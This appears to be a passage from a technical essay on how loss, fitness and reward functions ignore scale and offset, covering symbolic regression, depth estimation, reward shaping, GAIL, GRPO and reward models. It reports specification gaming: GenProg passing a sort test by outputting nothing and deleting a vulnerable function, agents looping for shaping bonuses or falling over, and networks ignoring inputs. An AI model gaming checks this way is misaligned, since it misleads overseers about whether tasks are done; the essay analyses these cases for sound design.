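Selecting formulas by squared error can eliminate one that has the right shape but is off by a constant. Haut, Banzhaf and Punch (2022), in *Correlation versus RMSE Loss Functions in Symbolic Regression Tasks*, retell an example from Maarten Keijzer in which 98% of runs found the target x², but only 16% found x² + 100. To see why, suppose x runs from −1 to 1 and the target is x² + 100. The formula x² has the right shape but is 100 too low everywhere, so its mean squared error is 10,000. A formula that ignores x and always outputs 100 has a mean squared error of only 0.2, so selection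 keeps it and discards x².

Keijzer (2003), in *Improving Symbolic Regression with Interval Arithmetic and Linear Scaling*, proposed linear scaling, which fits the best scale and offset (the constants derived above) to each formula before measuring its error. Combined with interval arithmetic, it improved results on 15 problems. Keijzer (2004), in *Scaled Symbolic Regression*, proved that scaled error can be expected to do better than unscaled error across all possible symbolic regression problems, and that it has an upper limit. The limit follows from the formula above because r² is never negative, so the scaled error is at most Var(t), the error of a formula that always outputs the mean.

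The scaling constants are part of the solution, so anyone who uses the formula needs them too. *Geometric semantic GP with linear scaling* (Nadizar, Sakallioglu and colleagues, 2024) computes them on the training data and reuses them unchanged on the test data. The paper compares two ways of handling them during evolution. The first, which follows Keijzer, uses the constants to score a formula and then discards them, so the formula's offspring inherit the unscaled version. The second writes them into the formula. On five artificial problems, both did better than evolution without scaling, and neither was clearly ahead. On six real-world problems, writing the constants into the formula gave better results. On some difficult datasets, however, scaling led to formulas that fitted the training data too closely and did worse on new data.

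Haut and colleagues evolved formulas using squared correlation alone, then fitted one scale and one offset after the last generation. They compared this with evolution by root mean squared error, which ranks formulas in the same order as mean squared error because it is the square root of that measure. The main test used 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. Each setting had 100 separate two-minute runs with a population of 300. The researchers then measured the root mean squared error of the best formulas on 200 new, noise-free points.

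With 20 training points and no noise, correlation-based evolution gave better formulas than error-based evolution on 82 of the 100 equations and tied on 17. It solved 41 perfectly, including 24 that error-based evolution did not. With 200 points, it did better on 81, tied on 17 and solved 46 perfectly. On the equation for the energy density of an electric field, εE²/2, error-based evolution got stuck around generation 200, while correlation-based evolution solved it by the second generation. The correlation-based method only had to find εE², which already correlates perfectly with the right answers, because the final step supplies the factor of one half.

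Reviewers had found it hard to believe that three training points were often enough. With only two points, any formula whose output changes in the right direction has a correlation of 1, because two points always lie on a line. Three is therefore the fewest that can tell such formulas apart. With three points, correlation solved 21 of the equations perfectly, but it did better than error on only 38, tied on 11 and did worse on 51. Haut and colleagues attribute the successes partly to the benchmark and conclude that about half of its equations are too easy. A later paper, *Active Learning in Genetic Programming* (Haut, Banzhaf and Punch, 2023), reports that 37 of the equations consistently needed only three points.

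Leaving the scale and offset until last makes it harder to recover an equation exactly when the data are noisy. Haut and colleagues multiplied the right answers by random factors, which ranged from 0.95 to 1.05 at what they call 10% noise. Searches scored by correlation then solved none of the 100 equations perfectly, while searches scored by error solved 13 with three data points and 17 with twenty. With twenty points, scoring by correlation still produced the better formula for 78 equations.

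Another of their tests returned a scaled and shifted version of the intended rule, which was 6.87 + 29.58√p, where p is the product of three of the five input variables. With 2,000 training points and 20% noise, the program returned 949.216 + 21.536√p. This formula has the right variables and the square root, and its correlation with the noise-free answers was 1, but it equals about 0.73 times the intended rule, plus 944. The researchers attribute the error to the final fitting step, since evolution had found the right shape despite the noise. The result was still better than those from error-based evolution on the same data. With only 200 points, the program stopped finding the right shape somewhere above 10% noise. At 14%, it returned a formula in p with no square root.

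These experiments compare correlation with *unscaled* error, so they don't show that correlation is better than Keijzer's scaled error. By the derivation above, squared correlation and scaled squared error should always select the same formulas. *Error and Correlation as Fitness Functions for Scaled Symbolic Regression* (Murphy, De Lima and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the two are interchangeable in practice. They performed equally well and produced formulas of similar size and diversity on most of 11 standard problems, but not on all. Since the two scores rank formulas identically in theory, the differences must come from something else, perhaps rounding, the treatment of formulas with constant output, or chance. Murphy and colleagues also tried selecting parents in two successive tournaments to combine the strengths of both scores. This produced smaller formulas and gave the best result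 on five of the problems.

Correlation has since become more common in this field. In *A comparison of tournament and lexicase selection paradigms in regression problems*, Bakurov, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found that choosing parents by tournament with a correlation score did significantly better than lexicase selection, which judges formulas on one training case at a time instead of combining all the cases into a single score. Correlation can't be calculated for a single case, so standard lexicase selection can't use it, but a variant that judges batches of cases also improved with it. According to *The Effects of Population Size on the Performance of BEAGLE* (2026), BEAGLE, which evolves populations of up to tens of millions of formulas on graphics processors, now uses a fitness based on squared correlation by default. Someone who runs it without changing the fitness function is therefore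 selecting for shape alone, perhaps without realising it.

The invariances also hold for neural networks, because the proofs depend only on the outputs, whatever produced them. The speed gains may not carry over fully, because many networks can shift every output by changing a single weight, so the obstacle that stopped Keijzer's runs from finding x² + 100 may be smaller for them. The final fitting step also needs a correct answer for each training case. Someone evolving a walking robot has only the distance walked, so there are no target outputs to fit the constants to.

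### Networks trained on differences between cases

Networks trained by gradient descent have close counterparts to these scores. Zhu and colleagues train networks so that the difference between each pair of outputs matches the difference between the right answers. If a network predicts age, its outputs for people aged 10, 20 and 70 should be 10 apart for the first two and 50 apart for the last two. Half the squared mismatch, averaged over all pairs, equals the variance of the errors. Adding a constant to every output doesn't change this score, because the differences stay the same. A second version first rescales all the differences to a standard overall size. It equals 1 − r, so multiplying every output by a positive constant doesn't change it either.

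Zhu and colleagues combine both with the mean absolute error, an ordinary score that supplies the missing scale and offset. In a plain average of the three, the correlation part may have little influence, because 1 − r is never more than 2 while the mean absolute error can be arbitrarily large. Taking the cube root of their product avoids this, but gives a perfect score whenever any one part is zero. C appears perfect because its 1 − r is zero, even though it has a mean absolute error of 3 and an error variance of 2. Zhu and colleagues also warn that such a product can concentrate training on the smallest part, and their own formula has an adjustable setting between the plain average and the product. They report good results on eight real-world tasks, but limit their claims to clean data without outliers or shifts between training and use.

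### Depth from a single photograph

Scale-and-shift-invariant scores are used most in depth estimation, where a network estimates how far away each point in a single photograph is. The photograph doesn't determine the scale, since a small room seen from nearby can produce the same image as a proportionally larger room seen from farther away. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026) distinguishes metric depth, in real units such as metres, from relative depth, which is correct only up to an unknown scale and sometimes an unknown shift.

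Training for relative depth began partly as a way to use more data. *Towards Robust Monocular Depth Estimation* (2019), which introduced the MiDaS system, combined datasets whose depth labels came in incompatible forms. Some gave only inverse depth (one divided by the distance), with an unknown scale and shift. An ordinary error measure would have penalised the network for failing to guess those arbitrary constants. The MiDaS loss instead shifts and scales both the prediction and the label to a standard position and size before comparing them.

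Adding a constant to every inverse depth changes the proportions of a scene. Two points at 1 and 2 metres have inverse depths of 1 and 0.5. Adding 0.5 to both gives 1.5 and 1, which correspond to distances of about 0.67 and 1 metre. The far point was twice as far away as the near one and is now one and a half times as far. So even the scene's proportions are uncertain until the shift is known.

Researchers often apply the same invariance when they test these networks. *The Fourth Monocular Depth Estimation Challenge* (2025) switched to fitting a scale and a shift to each entry's predictions by least squares, so that networks with different kinds of output could compete. Good scores under this method don't show that a network gets absolute distances right. In its tests of relative geometry, *MoGe-2* (2025) fits separate constants for each image, which hides even more, because the network's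 scale could differ in every image without affecting the score. For example, the dot counter D has an error of 0.76 on the mixed pictures when the scorer fits one scale and offset to the whole set. If the scorer fits separate constants for each dot size, D's error is zero and its area rule is hidden again.

The fitting can also distort the comparison. *BenchDepth* (2025) disturbed part of a perfect depth map. A few extreme values pulled the fitted scale and shift away from the correct ones, so the score no longer reflected the map's quality. The paper argues that this favours smooth predictions over sharp ones, and proposes judging depth networks by how well their unadjusted outputs work in other tasks.

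Depth models are still weakest at estimating absolute distance. *What the Averages Hide* (2026) finds that metric models continue to fail in everyday scenes, mostly by getting the scale wrong. *FoundationGeo* (2026) reports the best average results on metric depth across seven benchmarks, but the best method varied by dataset. *DfD-GS* (2026) explains that a single colour image leaves absolute depth ambiguous, so networks infer it largely from what they learned in training. The paper adds a physical cue, the blur of out-of-focus objects.

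Other work keeps a network that predicts relative depth and obtains the scale separately, much as Haut and colleagues do with formulas. *The Multipath Blind Spot* (2026) leaves the network unchanged and relies on an outside source for absolute depth. *Learning Image-Adaptive Scale Fields for Metric Depth Recovery* (2026) starts from a few points whose true distance is known and estimates a scale and a shift that can vary across the image. This is more flexible than using one scale and one shift for the whole image, but when few points are known, the values between them have to depend on assumptions about the scene.

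### A sorting test that checked only order

The researchers in the formula and depth work chose insensitive scores on purpose. GenProg, an automatic program-repair system, shows what happens when nobody has noticed the insensitivity. It evolves changes to faulty programs, which are ordinary software rather than neural networks, and its fitness function is the number of tests that a changed program passes. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, a retrospective by Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), describes GenProg as proof that useful repairs of non-trivial bugs were possible at all.

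MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program. Westley Weimer (2013) recalls in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* that the tests checked whether the output was in sorted order. GenProg's repair made the program always output nothing. Lehman and colleagues explain that this passed the tests because an empty list is not out of order.

The sorting test is even less sensitive than rank correlation. Rank correlation compares each output with the right answer for the same case, so a network can't pass by ignoring its input. The sorting test never compared the output with the input, so a program could have passed by always returning the list 1, 2, 3. If the test had also required the output to contain exactly the same items as the input, only the correctly sorted list would have passed. Weimer reports that more tests did produce a better repair. More tests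 also helped with a web server that had a security hole in its function for receiving data. With five tests, none of which used that function, GenProg deleted the function. After the researchers added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

Weimer recommends checking whether an empty program, one that loops forever, or one that always crashes could pass each test. For example, a program that prints nothing passes a test that only checks that the output lacks a certain bad phrase.

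Designers can test a fitness function before they train anything by scoring the outputs of deliberately wrong dot counters, such as n + 1, 2n and n². A counter that always reports 3 also belongs on the list. Its outputs have no variance, so the formula for correlation divides zero by zero, and the score depends on how the programmer handled that case.

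## Choosing the reward: scales and offsets that reinforcement learning leaves open

A dot counter trained by reinforcement learning could receive minus the squared error as its reward for each picture. If the designers double that reward and then add 10, the accurate network A still receives the most, and networks B and C, which report n + 1 and 2n, still lose reward for every error. Adding a constant to the reward therefore does not add one to the network's output. A dot counter gives only one answer per picture, but many agents take long sequences of actions that affect how long they keep receiving reward. For those agents, the reward's zero point can determine what they learn.

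### Changes of reward that keep the best policy

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing an action in each state of its environment. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest return, which is the expected total of future rewards. In a task that never ends, designers usually discount future rewards to keep the total finite, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1.

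Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's return by that number, so the best policy stays the best. Adding a constant k to every reward in a never-ending task adds k + γk + γ²k + … = k/(1 − γ) to every return. If γ is 0.99 and k is 1, every policy's return rises by 100, so their ranking doesn't change.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a much larger family of harmless changes. They were studying reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to speed up learning but can teach the wrong behaviour. In a well-known case, researchers rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus forever.

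Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designers give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and whenever the agent moves from s to s′ they add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. For a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains, the starting state doesn't depend on the policy, and the end term vanishes as T grows if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. From a given start, every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount.

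Suppose the bicycle's potential had been minus its distance from the goal. Without discounting, riding a metre closer would add 1 to the reward and riding a metre away would subtract 1, so the shaping rewards around a loop would sum to zero. With discounting, some steps around a loop can still add reward, and the sum need not be zero. But *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the discounted sum of shaping rewards over a whole run is the same for every policy, so no agent can raise its return by looping.

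The added constant is a special case. If every state has the potential Φ = −k/(1 − γ), the extra reward at each step is γΦ − Φ = k.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse: any addition that is not of this form can make a worse policy optimal, unless the designers know more about the environment. For a single known environment, Skalse and Abate (2023) show in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if one can be turned into the other by some combination of potential-based shaping, positive scaling, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering the action's average reward. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 4 for one and 0 for the other is equivalent to a reward of 2 for both.

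Designers who care only about the best policy have more freedom, since they can also lower the reward for any action that was already inferior. But Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that practical algorithms may not find the best policy, so preserving the whole ranking of policies is safer.

### When episodes can end

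Adding a constant k to every reward can change which policy is optimal if the agent's actions affect when an episode ends. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues require the potential to be zero in terminal states, where the episode stops. Adding k would require a potential of −k/(1 − γ) in every state, including terminal ones, so it no longer counts as potential-based shaping.

Suppose an agent can reach a goal in 5 steps, which pays 10 and ends the episode, or it can wait for 100 steps, which pays nothing. Without discounting, the totals are:

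| Added to the reward at each step | Reaching the goal | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 | −100 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 100 |

Waiting becomes the better policy once the constant exceeds 10/95, or about 0.105. Doubling all the original rewards would have changed the totals to 20 and 0, without changing which policy is better.

A negative constant is safe here but harmful in tasks where the agent is supposed to keep going. If a walking robot receives a reward of 1 for each step it stays upright, its total is 5 if it falls after 5 steps and 100 if it lasts 100 steps. Subtracting 2 per step changes these totals to −5 and −100, so the robot now maximizes its total reward by falling over immediately.

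Neuroevolution has the same weakness if fitness is the total reward collected in a trial. An algorithm that keeps the best twenty of a hundred networks uses only the order of their totals, so doubling every total doesn't change which ones it keeps. But adding a bonus for each step can change the order in favour of networks whose trials last longer.

This can be fixed by having both choices earn the constant for the same number of steps. If the agent that reaches the goal still receives 1 for each of the remaining 95 steps, its total is 110, compared with 100 for waiting, which restores the original difference of 10.

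### Survival bias in imitation learning

The zero point is easier to overlook when a program learns the reward from examples. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations without seeing the true reward. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a given step came from the expert rather than the agent. A common choice of reward is −log(1 − D), which is higher the more the step resembles the expert's. This reward is never negative, and the agent receives nothing after an episode ends, so ending an episode early can only reduce its total reward.

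*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows the consequence in a task with two states and a goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent moves from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so D is 0.5 for it. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3. The expert never moves back from 2 to 1, so D is 0 for that move. With logarithms to base 10, the rewards for these moves are about 0.30, 0.48 and 0. If γ is 0.99, the expert's route returns 0.77 and the detour returns 1.06, so the agent earns more by taking the detour than by copying the expert.

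A better discriminator would not necessarily fix this problem, which *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls survival bias. The paper considers an ideal discriminator that gives a reward of R whenever the agent does what the expert would do in that state, and 0 otherwise. An agent that alternates forever between an expert action and a step back receives R every second step. With γ at 0.99, its discounted return is about 50R, compared with only 1.99R for a two-step expert route.

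In tasks that reward survival, the same bias can make imitation look more successful than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns a bonus for each step it survives. They used an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every step, so the reward was the same positive constant whatever the robot did. The agent still scored around 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score. It also beat behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict the expert's actions directly from the demonstrations. A good score on Hopper with this reward is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything about the expert.

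The bias instead hurt learning when a simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. With the always-positive reward, the agent completely failed to learn the expert's policy from 600 demonstrations.

Other forms of the reward are also biased. The reward log(D) is never positive, so it encourages agents to end episodes early, which is a serious problem in survival tasks. A third form, log(D) − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative. But early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's clumsy steps from the expert's and gives most of them negative rewards, so agents often learn to end the episode instead of imitating the expert.

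Kostrikov and colleagues solve this by letting the discriminator also learn a reward for the time after an episode ends. They add an extra state, marked by an additional input, that the agent enters when an episode finishes and never leaves. If the expert's episodes end at the goal, being in that state looks like expert behaviour and is rewarded accordingly. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned from human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. They also tried adding the formula for the total reward after the end, γ·r/(1 − γ), directly to the last step's return, but training was much less stable. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that the method turns a task of limited length into an endless one and requires programmers to modify each environment to include the extra state.

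### Training with a penalty for leaving a reference policy

A language model produces one response to each prompt, so if it receives a single reward for the whole response, it can't earn more by continuing. Adding a constant reward for each word would bring the length problem back, because longer responses would receive it more times.

Developers often want the trained model to stay close to the one they started from, which is called the reference policy. They subtract a penalty from the reward. For a prompt x, the quantity to maximise is

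average of r(x, y) − β · average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

Here y is a response, r is its reward, and π and π_ref are its probabilities under the model being trained and the reference policy. The averages are over responses from the trained model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is

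π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To confirm this, we can rearrange the formula to r = β·log(π*/π_ref) + β·log Z(x) and put that in place of r. The quantity to maximise becomes β·log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Since Z(x) doesn't depend on π, the maximum is where the divergence is zero, at π = π*.

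Adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt multiplies every exp(r/β) by the same factor, which Z(x) cancels. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. But multiplying the rewards by a positive number a has the same effect as dividing β by a.

For example, suppose the reference policy gives a dull answer 80% of the time and a good one 20% of the time, with rewards of 0 and 1. If β is 1, the best policy gives the good answer about 40% of the time. Changing the rewards to 10 and 11 makes no difference. Either changing them to 0 and 2 or halving β raises the figure to 65%.

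Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that take many actions and receive a bonus for acting unpredictably. Potential-based shaping leaves the agents' best policy unchanged, but multiplying the reward by a positive constant can change it. Designers who rescale the reward in this kind of training therefore have to change β or the bonus by the same factor.

### Rewards compared within a group

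Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method common for language models, removes both the offset and the scale. It samples several responses to the same prompt and gives each an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

where the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If we replace every reward r with a·r + b, with a positive, the mean becomes a·mean + b and the standard deviation is multiplied by a. Both constants cancel. Rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1 give advantages of −1, −1, 1 and 1, and so do rewards of 3, 3, 13 and 13.

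*ViRA* (2026) proves this for constants that differ from group to group. *SetGRPO* (2026) describes a GRPO variant with the same normalisation and checks the property on frozen groups of responses. Shifting all the rewards in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, did not systematically change the training coefficients. Reversing the sign of the rewards, or altering responses individually, can change them.

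Dividing by each group's standard deviation discards the size of reward differences, which can be meaningful. ViRA gives the example of a group of 12 responses in which one earns a slightly lower reward than the other eleven. That response's advantage is −3.32, however small the difference. A wrong answer in a group where half the answers are right has an advantage of only −1, so a trivial shortfall can count over three times as much as a real error. Programs often add a small number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this limits the effect only when the differences are extremely small. ViRA instead divides by one number for the whole batch of prompts, which preserves the relative sizes of advantages.

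Normalising rewards also changes the relative strength of the KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. If the penalty's coefficient β is fixed, dividing rewards by a standard deviation of 0.1 gives them ten times as much weight against the penalty as dividing by 1. In effect, GRPO uses a different β for each prompt, with the weakest penalty where rewards vary least. *CorrGRPO* (2026) points out that rescaling the advantages rescales the reward part of the training signal, but generally not the full objective if β stays the same.

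GRPO's insensitivity to scale also applies only to the total reward, not to the separate scores that make it up. Suppose designers add a score for correctness to a score for style. One response gets 3 for correctness and 0 for style, and another gets 0 and 2, so the totals are 3 and 2. Doubling the style score changes the totals to 3 and 4, which reverses the preference. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that such reversals can happen and avoids them by standardising each score before adding. This removes the effect of the units, including any that the designers chose on purpose. With only these two responses in the group, each would get +1 for one score and −1 for the other, and they would tie.

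### Reward models

The reward for a language model's response often comes from another network, a reward model, whose output is itself a number. Here an invariance can leave an error in a learned rule. Reward models usually learn from human comparisons: people see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The standard Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that response y beats response z as

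1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, z)))).

The predicted choice between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores. If a network adds 5 to every score for one prompt and subtracts 2 from every score for another, it predicts the same choices and has the same training error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a formal proposition and warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of value.

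The unit of the scores is less arbitrary than their zero point. Doubling all the scores would make the predicted choices more lopsided, so how often people disagree gives information about the size of the gaps between scores. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues find that noiseless comparisons between sequences of actions reveal only the order of their scores, but that with the right kind of noise the comparisons also reveal the size of the gaps.

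Whether the free offset matters depends on how people use the scores:

| Use of the scores | Effect of a different offset for each prompt | Effect of one positive scale for all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best response to a prompt | none | none |
| Training with a KL penalty | none | same as changing β |
| Training with GRPO's advantages | none | none |
| Keeping the best 30% of responses to many prompts | changes which are kept | none |
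| Keeping every response above a fixed score | changes which are kept | changes which are kept |

Keeping the best 30% is a common way to select training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, studied reward models used for this selection. They first calculated what share of the variation in scores was between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. On the HelpSteer2 dataset, the share was 0.34 to 0.64 for six open reward models and −0.01, effectively zero, for human ratings. Three of the six models were trained on ratings, which does penalise offsets, so training on comparisons cannot fully explain the models' higher shares.

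The offsets made fixed thresholds unreliable. For five of the six models, a threshold set to keep 30% of the responses in one half of another dataset, HelpSteer, kept 26 to 35% in the other half but 46 to 60% in HelpSteer2. *InfAlign* (2024) reported an earlier, smaller test that used one reward model to score 100 responses to each of 10 prompts and compared the scores with their ranks. The scores did not match the ranks for most prompts, and the size of the mismatch varied by prompt.

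Removing the offsets can make the selection worse, which suggests that they are not pure noise. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on HelpSteer by generating 12 reference responses to each prompt and subtracting their mean score, a change that preserves the order of the responses to each prompt. With the raw scores, the selected 30% had an average human rating of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting the reference means lowered the average for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33. Two language models acting as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, also selected worse responses after the adjustment.

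So the offsets contained useful information about which prompts had good responses on average, even in models whose training on comparisons did not require it. Much of this information seems to depend on the prompt. When the researchers replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the correlation between the models' and humans' average scores for each prompt fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. The theorem implies only that comparisons do not determine the offsets, not that a trained network's offsets will be random.

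The researchers then trained their own small reward models in three ways. The mean squared error over the responses to one prompt is the variance of the errors plus the square of the mean error, as in the formula above. One group of models trained on both parts, another on the variance alone, and a control group on both parts but with the average ratings shuffled between prompts. Among models with 1.7 billion weights, those trained with the correct averages made selections rated 0.118 higher than those trained on the variance alone and 0.111 higher than those trained with shuffled averages. Models trained on the variance alone ordered two responses to the same prompt slightly more accurately (0.761 against 0.753). A benchmark that tests only such pairs would therefore have ranked them higher, even though they selected worse data.

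The gains are modest, and a preliminary test found no difference between language models fine-tuned on data selected with and without the offsets. The researchers also tried correcting the scores of trained reward models with formulas fitted to human ratings, but none of the formulas clearly improved on the raw scores for new prompts.

### Value estimates

Many reinforcement-learning agents contain a network that estimates each action's Q-value, the return from taking that action in a given state. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate. If the true values of turning left and right are 7 and 9, an agent with estimates of 107 and 109 still turns right.

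Potential-based shaping produces such offsets by design. It lowers the best policy's Q-values in each state s by Φ(s) for every action, so the same action still has the highest value. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) contrasts this with potentials that also depend on the action. The offset then differs between actions, and the agent has to add it back before choosing one.

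As with the dot counters, an offset can still cause errors when someone compares estimates from states with different offsets or checks an estimate against a fixed threshold. For example, an operator might stop a robot when its estimated return falls below 20.

A constant error in the Q-values affects the training error, unlike an offset in a comparison-trained reward model. Agents commonly update an estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate for the next state. If every estimate is too high by b, this target is too high by only γb, so a full round of updates multiplies the error by γ. With γ at 0.99, halving the error takes 69 rounds. The agent may choose well long before its estimates are accurate, and someone who judges it only by its actions would not notice the error.

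A constant can also affect learning before the agent has settled on a policy. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the benefit of shaping depends on the initial Q-values. If untried actions start at zero, an action the agent has tried can look better or worse than the others merely because of where the potential is set to zero. Shifting the potential by a constant can therefore speed up learning without changing the best policy. The paper confirms this in simple grid worlds and in two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car up a hill.

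### Graders trained to rank

The closest real counterparts to B and C are networks that learn to grade from rewards for putting items in the right order. *VisualQuality-R1* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train a model that takes an image and a written instruction, reasons in words and then rates the image's quality from 1 to 5. The model rates each image six times. The training program subtracts another image's average rating from each rating, divides the difference by the combined spread of the two sets of ratings, and converts the result into a probability that the image being rated is better. The reward is high if this probability agrees with the order of the human ratings.

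If the model adds one to all its ratings, the gaps between them stay the same, and if it doubles them, the gaps and the spread both double. An offset or positive scale therefore doesn't change the reward, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The instruction to use numbers from 1 to 5 gives the model a rough anchor, but the ranking reward doesn't enforce it. Wu and colleagues report their results as Pearson and rank correlations, which offsets and positive scales don't change either.

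They chose this design because different groups of human raters use different scales, and a ranking reward can combine their data without converting the ratings to a common scale. The results support the choice. Adding a second training dataset raised the model's average rank correlation on eight test sets from 0.777 to 0.791. For a rival model trained to match the human scores, the correlation fell from 0.766 to 0.759. However, *PreResQ-R1* (2025) notes that ranking methods sacrifice the absolute calibration of scores, which makes it hard to compare scores across datasets.

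Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MR-IQA*, changed the reward so that it fixes the unit but still leaves the offset open. The reward is highest when the gap between the model's ratings of two images equals the gap between the human ratings. In one example, people rated two artificially degraded images 2.96 and 2.32, and the model rated them 4.10 and 3.50. The model's gap of 0.60 is close to the human gap of 0.64, but both its ratings are more than a point too high, which is almost exactly B's error.

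The change of dataset may also have contributed to the offset, because the model had trained on ordinary photographs from one dataset and these two images came from another. A comparison model that had learned to match human numbers on the same training photographs gave both images 3.83, which missed the difference between them and was also more than a point too high on average. On two photographs from the training dataset, Li and colleagues' model was only 0.25 too high. These few examples don't show how large the offset usually is, but they suggest that no single correction would work for every kind of image.

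Across six test sets, the gap-based reward gave an average Pearson correlation of 0.831, compared with 0.776 for a ranking reward in the style of Wu and colleagues on the same underlying model. The average rank correlations were closer, at 0.810 and 0.792. The ranking reward seems to have taught the order fairly well but the spacing less well, as expected from a reward that does not distinguish "slightly better" from "much better".

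Language models that grade text make similar errors without any training on ranking rewards. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) found that every model it tested gave scores that were higher on average and less spread out than human reviewers' scores in every funding call. The paper treats rank correlation as the only useful measure of accuracy and notes that users who need the human scale can shift and rescale the scores. In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026), a model's ratings of 195 counselling sessions had a standard deviation of 0.44, against 0.99 for the experts'. The model ranked the sessions with some success, but its average error was only 0.07 to 0.17 smaller than if it had given every session the experts' mean rating.

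Predictions can vary less than the right answers and still be correctly scaled. By the previous section's formula for the best rescaling, squared error is smallest when the predictions' standard deviation equals that of the right answers multiplied by the correlation between the two. A spread 0.44 times the experts' would therefore be about right for a grader whose correlation with the experts was also 0.44. Stretching that grader's ratings to match the experts' spread would make them less accurate.

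Correcting a grader therefore requires some right answers, not just knowledge of how human scores are usually distributed. *Decoupling Perception and Calibration* (2026) fine-tunes an image grader on a small set of images with human ratings. The training loss combines the squared error, which fixes the zero and the unit, with one minus the Pearson correlation. The example from Li and colleagues suggests that those images should come from the same source as the ones the grader will rate.

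## Choosing training cases that separate the intended rule from its rivals

Network D, which reports total dot area, scores well even on an exact measure such as squared error, because the total area equals the number of dots in every training picture. Area is a confound, a feature of the training inputs that varies together with the intended one, so a network can score well by using either.

A finite set of answers never settles which function produced them. The philosopher Saul Kripke made this point in 1982 with an invented operation called "quus", where x quus y equals x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers fit both plus and quus, so those answers alone don't settle whether 68 and 57 should make 125 or 5. Dot counting has such rivals too. The rule n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) is right for one to five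 dots, because one of the brackets is always zero, but it gives 126 for six dots. Training on six dots as well would rule out this formula, but multiplying the product by (n − 6) gives another wrong rule that fits all six cases.

No designer could rule out every rival of this kind, and a network is unlikely to learn that formula anyway. The rivals to worry about are those that a network learns at least as easily as the intended rule.

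### Foraging networks that ignored the food

The order of the training cases can introduce a confound. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune encountered one while studying whether networks made of separate modules forget less of an old skill when they learn a new one. In the design published in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (2015), simulated organisms must learn during their lives which items are safe to eat. Evolution sets each network's wiring, and some connections then change with experience.

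Each network has ten inputs. Four show which summer item is present, four show which winter item is present, and the last two signal a reward after eating food and a punishment after eating poison. A single output determines whether the network eats. Each season lasts five days, and the network encounters each of that season's four items once a day. A lifetime is three summers and three winters, or 120 decisions. Two items in each season are food and two are poison, and the program reassigns them at random so that networks can't evolve with the answers wired in.

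At first, the researchers randomised which items were food but always alternated food and poison. Lehman and colleagues recount that evolution produced high-scoring networks that had almost no connections or internal neurons and ignored most of their sensory input. The researchers found that these networks reversed their most recent reward, so they alternated between eating and refusing, whatever the item was.

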